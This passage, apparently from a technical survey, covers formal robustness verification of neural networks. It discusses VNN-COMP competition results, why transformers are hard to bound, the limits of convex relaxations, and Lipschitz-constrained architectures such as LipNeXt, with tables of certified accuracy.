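The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier can handle a network. α,β-CROWN has solved every competition problem on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only about 60% of those on two vision transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters each. Depth, width, the number of inputs that can vary, the number of unstable neurons and the types of operation all matter. The operations in a transformer are especially hard to bound.

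### The verification competition

These results come from VNN-COMP, a competition that has run every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits can add up to at most six hours. Each team picks one of three cloud machines of equal price, two of which have a GPU. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

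*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verifiers on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 points in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, scored 2,279.

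The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 160 |
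| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 175 | 177 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The shares are not directly comparable, because some benchmarks leave out the easy cases. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that a CROWN-like method could verify or a strong attack could break, and set a limit of 100 seconds for each remaining image. They also removed easy images from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. The time limit for the VGG-16 instances averaged about 20 minutes, and neither competition report gives their radii. Solving all 18 instances therefore shows that 138 million parameters don't by themselves prevent verification, but not that verifiers can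 certify VGG-16 at a radius useful in practice.

### Depth and width

Depth hurts interval bounds most. Take a stack of L linear layers without ReLUs, with n neurons per layer and random, normally distributed weights. The stack is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of all the weight matrices, in which positive and negative contributions largely cancel. IBP multiplies the absolute values of the weights instead, so nothing cancels. On average, its intervals are too wide by a factor of

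(2n/π)^((L − 1)/2)

With 1,024 neurons per layer, each extra layer makes the intervals another 25.5 times too wide, and four layers make them about 17,000 times too wide. DeepPoly and CROWN lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, so they are exact on such a stack. Depth matters for them mainly because these losses accumulate over more layers.

Training can prevent much of this. The CIFAR-100 networks in the competition have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and their developers used CROWN bounds in training. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances that remained after the easy ones were removed. Müller and colleagues' 34-layer network took milliseconds per image to verify, but it classified only 35.6% of the images correctly.

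A 2026 benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen compares network widths directly. He trained the seven-layer benchmark network and a wider version of it with MTL-IBP, then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
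| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the normal network's certified accuracy is about one point higher than AD-CERT's 65.08%. The wide network classifies more images correctly but has a lower certified accuracy, which may be entirely due to the verifier timing out. If every timeout were a robust image, the wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the normal network's 72.62%. If none were, the figures would be 60.28% and 66.04%. The results therefore don't show which network is more robust, even though the wide network's timeouts alone took almost 400 hours.

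Kaulen chose 60 of these images for the competition, ten per network. α,β-CROWN had previously spent more than 100 seconds on 36 of them, and 18 of those were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average of six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN but no search, also refuted 11 but proved none.

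### Varying inputs and unstable neurons

A large network can be easy to verify if few of its inputs vary, because the verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. The biggest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

Changing one pixel of an image also leaves most of the network's early layers unchanged. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, at every position of a 224 by 224 image, for a total of 3.2 million neurons. One pixel affects at most 576 of them, and the rest keep known, fixed values, so they need no relaxation. The affected region grows in later layers, but the ranges there may still be narrow enough to leave most neurons stable.

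Unstable neurons can make verification harder even when the function stays the same. The Relusplitter benchmark takes networks from earlier competitions and rewrites them so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing any output. An identity shows how such a rewriting can work:

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. An ordinary ReLU would pass z on unchanged and need no relaxation. But with t = 2, both ReLUs in the identity are unstable, and DeepPoly's upper bound becomes ½z + 1.5, which is up to 1 too high. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, and 96 of those results were proofs. SuperSimple produced only 28 proofs, so most of the 96 seem to require a search or tighter bounds.

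### Operations that are hard to relax

For a ReLU with inputs between −r and r, the upper line is at most r/2 too high, so a smaller perturbation gives a smaller error. The error doesn't shrink this way for some other operations, such as the sign function used in the competition's traffic-sign networks. It outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so if the input range includes zero, the output can be either, however narrow the range. No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances in either year, but this is only weak evidence that proofs are hard for these networks, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the instances in 2025, leaving at most two to prove.

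Transformers combine several difficult operations. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each list by three fixed matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then mixes the values:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

output_i = Σ_j p_ij v_j

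Here d is the number of entries in a query vector. The score s_ij determines how much token j contributes to the new version of token i. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. If their ranges have widths w₁ and w₂, even the tightest convex bounds are off by w₁w₂/4 at the centre. An attention score sums d of these products and divides by √d, so with all widths equal to w the error can reach √d·w²/4. Doubling the widths quadruples this error. For d = 64 and w = 1, it is 2, and raising a score by 2 multiplies its exponential by 7.4.

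Suppose softmax attention assigns weights to two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens' values are exactly 1, the output must be 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval bounds treat the weights as independent, so they give a range from 0.24 to 1.76. With 16 tokens, the upper bound rises to 5.3. Linear bounds can preserve part of the relationship between the weights, but the last step still multiplies uncertain weights by values that are usually uncertain too.

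Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. If a token has two numbers, one between 1 and 2 and the other between −2 and −1, the first is always exactly 1 after normalisation. Interval arithmetic bounds both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5, which gives a quotient anywhere from 0.2 to 5. If the lower bound on the standard deviation approaches zero, the upper bound on the quotient can become very large.

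Branch and bound also works less well on these operations. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error, but splitting the range of an exponential or a product only reduces the error, because the two smaller pieces are still curved. The verifier may therefore have to split the same quantity many times.

### Results for transformers and language models

The α,β-CROWN team simplified the competition's two vision transformers so that they could be verified. One has two layers and the other has three, and each layer has three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation). The team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a linear step after training because its mean and variance are then fixed. They trained both networks mainly with PGD attacks and added a small IBP term for the three-layer one. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21%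 of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified is ordinary robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

| Verifier | Proofs out of 200, 2025 | Proofs out of 200, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 |
| n2v | – | 20 |
| ACT | – | 200 |

ACT's perfect score calls for caution, because the organisers detect a false proof when another verifier finds a counterexample, and this benchmark excludes nearly all images that have one. A program that always answered "robust" would probably also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers in the main track and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. In 2025, another verifier, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, but 19 were found to be wrong when the organisers allowed a tiny numerical tolerance in checking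 counterexamples. ACT may have made a real advance, but α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are better supported. Apart from ACT, no verifier improved on its 2025 result.

When few inputs vary, verifiers have handled larger networks that contain attention. The image generators in the competition produce a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Some of these models include a vision transformer. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance when that distance and four numbers controlling the scene vary within small ranges. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances in 2026. Several verifiers also solved all 60 instances for an aircraft-taxiing controller that includes a vision transformer and has 203,000 parameters and four inputs.

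For text, tools in the competition verify only a small network attached to a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the result into two classes. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. The tools try to verify that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box, which is the smallest one containing the 30-number representations of generated paraphrases and misspellings of a sentence.

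α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, under a limit of 20 seconds each. A proof says nothing about Sentence-BERT itself, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. NeuralSAT's developers have started work on verifying GPT models with a method called ZonoGPT, but the competition has no benchmark for text-generating models. Randomised smoothing can cover large pretrained models because it only has to run them.

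### Functions that a relaxation can't bound exactly

Some limits come from the relaxation itself. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions a ReLU network can represent in a way that lets a relaxation find the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. They considered continuous functions made of straight pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks compute.

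For example, the next table shows two ways of writing the absolute value of x with ReLUs, and the bounds that each relaxation gives for x between −1 and 1. The true range is [0, 1]. In this table, DeepPoly always uses 0 as its lower slope, and the triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines.

| Network | IBP | DeepPoly | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
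| 2 ReLU(x) − x | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for IBP, no other network would do better on every interval. When IBP adds several terms, it sums their maximums as if they all occurred at the same input. This gives the exact maximum on every small interval around 0 only if each term that varies there is V-shaped, rising equally on both sides. A ReLU can't turn a straight line into a V, so its input must already be a V, possibly upside down. The same argument applies to each earlier layer. But every neuron's input in the first layer is a straight line, so no finite network can meet the condition.

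Baader and colleagues extended the analysis to the other relaxations. "Yes" in the table means that a suitable network exists for every function of that type. A monotone function never switches between rising and falling, and a convex one never bends downwards.

| Functions | IBP | DeepPoly | Triangle | Several neurons relaxed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
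| One input, convex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any | No | Open | Open | Yes |
| Several inputs, monotone and convex | No | No | No | Not covered |

Tighter relaxations are also exact for more of the networks that can represent a given function. A convex function with k bends needs one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, which gives 2^k possible networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, whereas DeepPoly is exact for far fewer. Having more such networks might make a good one easier to find in training, if researchers can overcome the optimisation problems that tight bounds cause.

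With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as the larger of x and y:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The upper line gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ ½(x − y) + ½, so the bound on the whole expression, y + ReLU(x − y), is ½(x + y) + ½. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. Solving the relaxed problem exactly still gives 1.5, so a better solver can't tighten the bound. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function gives exact triangle bounds on every box, so a larger network or longer training can't remove the error on every box.

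More computation helps only if the verifier does more than relax each ReLU separately. In this example, splitting on the sign of x − y is enough, because the expression equals x in one case and y in the other. The verifier can also treat the maximum as a single operation and compute its range directly from the ranges of x and y.

It is less clear how much of the accuracy lost in certified training these theorems explain. They rule out only bounds that are exact on every possible box, while a certificate needs just a positive margin on one small box around each image. An earlier theorem, from 2020, showed that some ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, with interval bounds that are almost exact on every box. The impossibility results therefore don't set an upper limit on certified accuracy, although such a network may have to be very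 large and training may not find it.

### Three reasons a network may be out of reach

Bound-based methods can fail on a network because they run out of memory or time, because the bounds are too loose, or because certified training makes the network too inaccurate. More computation helps to a different extent in each case.

| Reason | Example | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier can't finish computing the bounds | Full CROWN bounds for a standard vision transformer | More memory and faster hardware help directly |
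| The bounds are too loose | Adversarially trained image classifiers | Searching helps, but the number of cases can grow exponentially |
| Certified training costs too much accuracy | CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 | Wider networks and more tuning have helped little |

Memory would be the first obstacle to certifying a vision transformer of ordinary size. The standard ViT-Base model divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head computes a score for every pair of patches, or about 461,000 scores per layer. In the later layers, each score depends on the whole image, so its linear bound has 150,528 coefficients. Storing one bound for every score in a single layer would take 278 gigabytes, before counting any adjustable slopes. Processing the scores in portions would reduce the memory needed but not the computation.

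For most adversarially trained networks of the benchmark's size, a verifier can compute CROWN bounds for one image, but the bounds are too loose to show a positive margin at the usual radii. A GPU with more memory would let the verifier process more cases at once in the search that follows, but it wouldn't tighten the initial bounds.

Certified training can solve both problems and still produce a network too inaccurate to be useful. With standard training, the seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The certified versions in the 2026 competition reach 83.54% at a radius of 2/255 and 57.19% at 8/255. At the larger radius, verification timed out on only 1.34% of the test images, so faster verification could add very little to certified accuracy. Making the network wider raised its standard accuracy by half a percentage point but lowered its certified accuracy by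 almost a point.

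## Networks whose sensitivity is limited by design

Bound-based verifiers must calculate how far each neuron can move for every image. A network with a built-in Lipschitz constant doesn't need this analysis because its design guarantees that its scores can't change faster than a known rate for any input. Checking an image takes a single forward pass, and most of the extra computation happens during training. The largest network of this kind has 2 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the seven-layer benchmark network. However, its guarantee covers a different kind of perturbation, and it misclassifies many unaltered photographs.

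### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin m, and no margin can change by more than K per unit of change in the input. An input change of length r then reduces the margin by at most Kr, so the correct class keeps its lead as long as Kr is below m. The certified radius is therefore

m / K

Researchers usually control the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores, which then limits K. Under the ℓ2 norm, K is at most √2·L. If the list of scores can move a distance of 1, the gap between two scores shrinks most when the higher one falls by 1/√2 and the lower one rises by 1/√2, which closes the gap by √2. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full amount, so the bound is 2L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the formula for every ℓp norm.

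If a network with L = 1 scores an image 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 0.5 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Researchers often express such radii in steps of 1/255, the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so this one is about 90/255. A certificate at the common test radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and one at radius 1 requires 1.41.

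A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of 0.24.

Once the forward pass is done, certifying the output takes little arithmetic. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report that this step takes about 8 milliseconds per output on a laptop, including reading and printing text, whatever the size of the model. By comparison, the complete verifier in Mao and colleagues' benchmark averaged 27 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

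The method also works for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compute a radius for each pixel and use the radii to count how many pixels' classes an attack could change at once. An attack of length ε can change a group of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If every pixel has a radius of 0.01, for example, an attack of length 0.1 can change at most 100 pixels. On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computing the certificates took less than 0.1 seconds per image, and the method was around 600 times faster than randomised smoothing.

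### Why the layers have to be nearly orthogonal

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers use an upper bound. A linear layer stretches a change in its input by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never stretches a change. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore gives a valid bound for the network.

This bound is often very loose, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million while the true constant is still 1, so every certified radius would be about a million times too small.

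Analysing all the layers together gives a tighter bound on a network's sensitivity. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes doing this with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. In the paper's training method, the time this step takes grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons take a thousand times as long. According to Brau and colleagues, a tighter bound doesn't by itself produce useful certificates, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the class boundaries away from the images.

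An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. The product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the exact constant for a stack of such layers rather than an overestimate.

Designers must also choose the nonlinear functions carefully. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the second layer adds two numbers, which can stretch a change by another factor of √2. The product of these factors is 2, although the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

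Many of these networks therefore replace the ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values. The first layer can then produce (x/√2, −x/√2), which MaxMin turns into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Each step now has a constant of 1, so the bound is exact.

### What orthogonal layers cost in training

Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss brings the matrix close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly guarantee orthogonality. Many designs instead train unrestricted parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix in every forward pass. The backward pass then has to differentiate through the conversion. After training, most designs can store the converted matrices and skip the conversion.

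The Cayley transform, for example, starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one whose transpose is −A, and computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

A fully connected layer needs one such matrix inversion. A convolutional layer is harder because making its small kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. It therefore uses a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, then converts each of those matrices. An input with 16 by 16 positions produces 256 matrices, although symmetry makes about half of them redundant.

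Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced a layer called BRO that reduces this work. It computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged. V has fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert is smaller. The table gives their estimates of the number of multiplications, for a batch of b images with s × s positions, c channels and kernels of k × k. The number of iterations is t, and κ is a fraction that depends on how many columns V has.

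| Layer | Conversion | Processing the images | Converting the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | None | bs²c²k² | None |
| SOC | Series for a matrix exponential | bs²c²k²t | c²k²t |
| LOT | Newton's method for a matrix square root | bs²c² | 4s²c³t |
| Cayley | Matrix inversion | bs²c² | s²c³ |
| BRO | Inversion of a smaller matrix | bs²c² | s²c³κ |

SOC remains slow after training because it runs t convolutions per layer for every image. The layers that use Fourier transforms need a lot of memory during training. By Lai and colleagues' formulas, a layer with 512 channels and 16 by 16 positions needs roughly 400 megabytes for the Cayley conversion, compared with 9 megabytes for an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel. LOT would need more than 10 gigabytes with ten Newton steps.

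When Lai and colleagues put different layers into the same architecture, the choice of layer affected computation far more than robustness. Memory limited them to two LOT layers or six Cayley layers, but they could fit all twelve with BRO or SOC. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

LiResNet, an earlier residual network, avoids the conversion. It estimates each block's constant by power iteration and adds a penalty for large constants to the loss. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. This takes little computation, but the estimate approaches the true constant from below. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of twelve layers, the certified radii would be 85% too large.

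Certificates of this kind have been wrong in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's team found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a related method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that radius.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dispensed with both conversion and power iteration. Their optimiser moves each weight matrix along the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface that contains all orthogonal matrices of a given size. It first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. From the rest it computes a skew-symmetric matrix A, scaled by the learning rate, and updates the weights X by

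X ← X exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is simply a rotation.

Computing the full exponential at every update would be too slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, which makes A small. If the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt cuts off the exponential's power series after the A²/2 term. It adds one or two terms for larger updates and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

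For a rotation by 0.01 radians, stopping the series after A would make every vector 1.00005 times as long, which compounds to a factor of about 148 over 100,000 updates. Including the squared term, A²/2, reduces the total growth to about 0.01%. LipNeXt removes the remaining drift by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

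The optimiser works on square matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine neighbouring parts of an image. Standard attention is unsuitable because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so it has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Replacing the product of query and key with a squared distance gives attention a Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

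LipNeXt uses shifts instead. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just moves the image, possibly with its sign reversed. Each LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(MRᵀS(R(X + p)) + b)

Here p is a learned signal that marks each position, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. The shift S moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. The function σ takes the absolute value of some channels, by default three quarters of them.

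A shift has no weights and needs no multiplications, but the network's certified accuracy depends on it. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 was 53.6%. Shifting every channel raised it to 67.4%, though the network may then have lost information about where features had been.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table shows ImageNet results that Hu and colleagues collected. Each cell in the last two columns gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius. The times are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest network on two such machines and converted its time to match.

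| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | – | 49.0%, 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
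| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Lai and colleagues built BRONet mainly from BRO layers. In their own tests, its certified accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than LiResNet's at a perturbation radius of 36/255. The BRO layers contributed only 0.5 points of this gain. A new loss function, which puts less weight on images that already have a large margin, contributed 1.3 points.

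LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither network trains on generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet trains on an extra 2 million of them. BRONet also has about a twentieth as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, adding 4 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, a larger gain than LipNeXt's architecture gave.

The advance in speed is clearer. The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as the smaller LiResNet, but an epoch takes only 1.7 times as long. This is partly because LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. LiResNet had to use 32 bits because its calculations sometimes overflowed in bfloat16. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles poorly at low precision. Brau and colleagues caution that low precision makes LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depend on the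 arithmetic of the whole training process.

Lai and colleagues trained BRONet for 400 epochs. Training the largest LipNeXt for as many epochs would take about 950 GPU-hours. Smoothed DeepPoly training of a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters took about 700 GPU-hours on older GPUs.

Hu and colleagues tested scaling by varying network width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1.

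| Width, with 32 layers | Certified | Depth, with width 2,048 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each step in width doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2 points. Extra depth seems to stop helping at around 64 layers, but this is less certain. In another comparison, of networks with 1 billion parameters each, Hu and colleagues list the same 128-layer network at 28.9%, about two points higher, and do not explain the difference. The best network in that comparison had 32 layers.

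The steady gains from width suggest that these networks lack capacity. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that they generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. On small datasets, though, a larger network can overfit. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255.

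LipNeXt shows that certified networks can grow to billions of parameters, but growth alone raises certified accuracy slowly. On the full ImageNet dataset, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 1. At that rate, reaching 35% would take about ten more doublings, or 2 trillion parameters.

### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees per pixel

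All these ImageNet certificates use the ℓ2 norm, whereas most results for certified ReLU networks use ℓ∞. If every one of an image's d values changes by ε, the change has a Euclidean length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

r / √d

| Image | Values | ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
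| 224 by 224 photograph | 150,528 | 36/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 224 by 224 photograph | 150,528 | 1 | 0.66/255 |

For a photograph of this size, even radius 1 doesn't cover a change of one brightness level in every value. A radius of 36/255 covers one-level changes in at most 1,296 of the 150,528 values. It also covers a change of 36 levels in a single value, which an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 does not, so neither guarantee includes the other.

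Results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can be roughly compared on CIFAR-10, because an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees almost 2/255 under ℓ∞. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius is 45.9%, or 55.8% with generated images. The seven-layer ReLU network in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% at 2/255 under ℓ∞. LipNeXt may be more robust to ℓ∞ changes than the conversion can prove, but anyone who needs an ℓ∞ guarantee of this size would do better to train for it directly.

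A network can also have a built-in limit under ℓ∞. In SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, each neuron adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and computes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Changing each input by at most ε changes each entry in the sorted list by at most ε, and the sum by at most ε too. The network therefore has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1, and a margin m certifies a radius of m/2.

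Sorting also makes some functions easy to represent. A SortNet neuron can return the maximum of several non-negative inputs by putting all its weight on the largest entry, and its Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1. Even the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for ReLU networks that compute this function.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, well above the 35.84% of Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT. SortNet's standard accuracy there is 54.84%. At 2/255, AD-CERT does better, with a certified accuracy of 65.08% to SortNet's 56.94%. One likely reason is that SortNet limits sensitivity everywhere, while a ReLU network only has to be stable near the images, and a complete verifier can prove that it is.

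### Accuracy and existing models

The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Ordinary classifiers passed 80% years ago. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, explain part of this gap in accuracy. A low Lipschitz constant prevents the scores from changing sharply between similar images of different classes, so the network has to spread its probability more evenly between those classes.

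Rescaling a finished network doesn't increase its certified radius, because doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Training with a higher constant, however, can improve accuracy. In one of Chiron and colleagues' experiments, a network with a constant of 32 was much more accurate than one with a constant of 1. But a higher constant generally makes a network more sensitive to perturbations.

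The network also has to be trained with the constraint in place. In a convolutional network trained without it, the product of the layers' constants is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Attention and layer normalisation cause further problems in a standard vision transformer. To get this kind of certificate, the owner of such a model would have to train a replacement with a different architecture and accept its lower accuracy.

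## Randomised smoothing: certifying any architecture by repeated sampling

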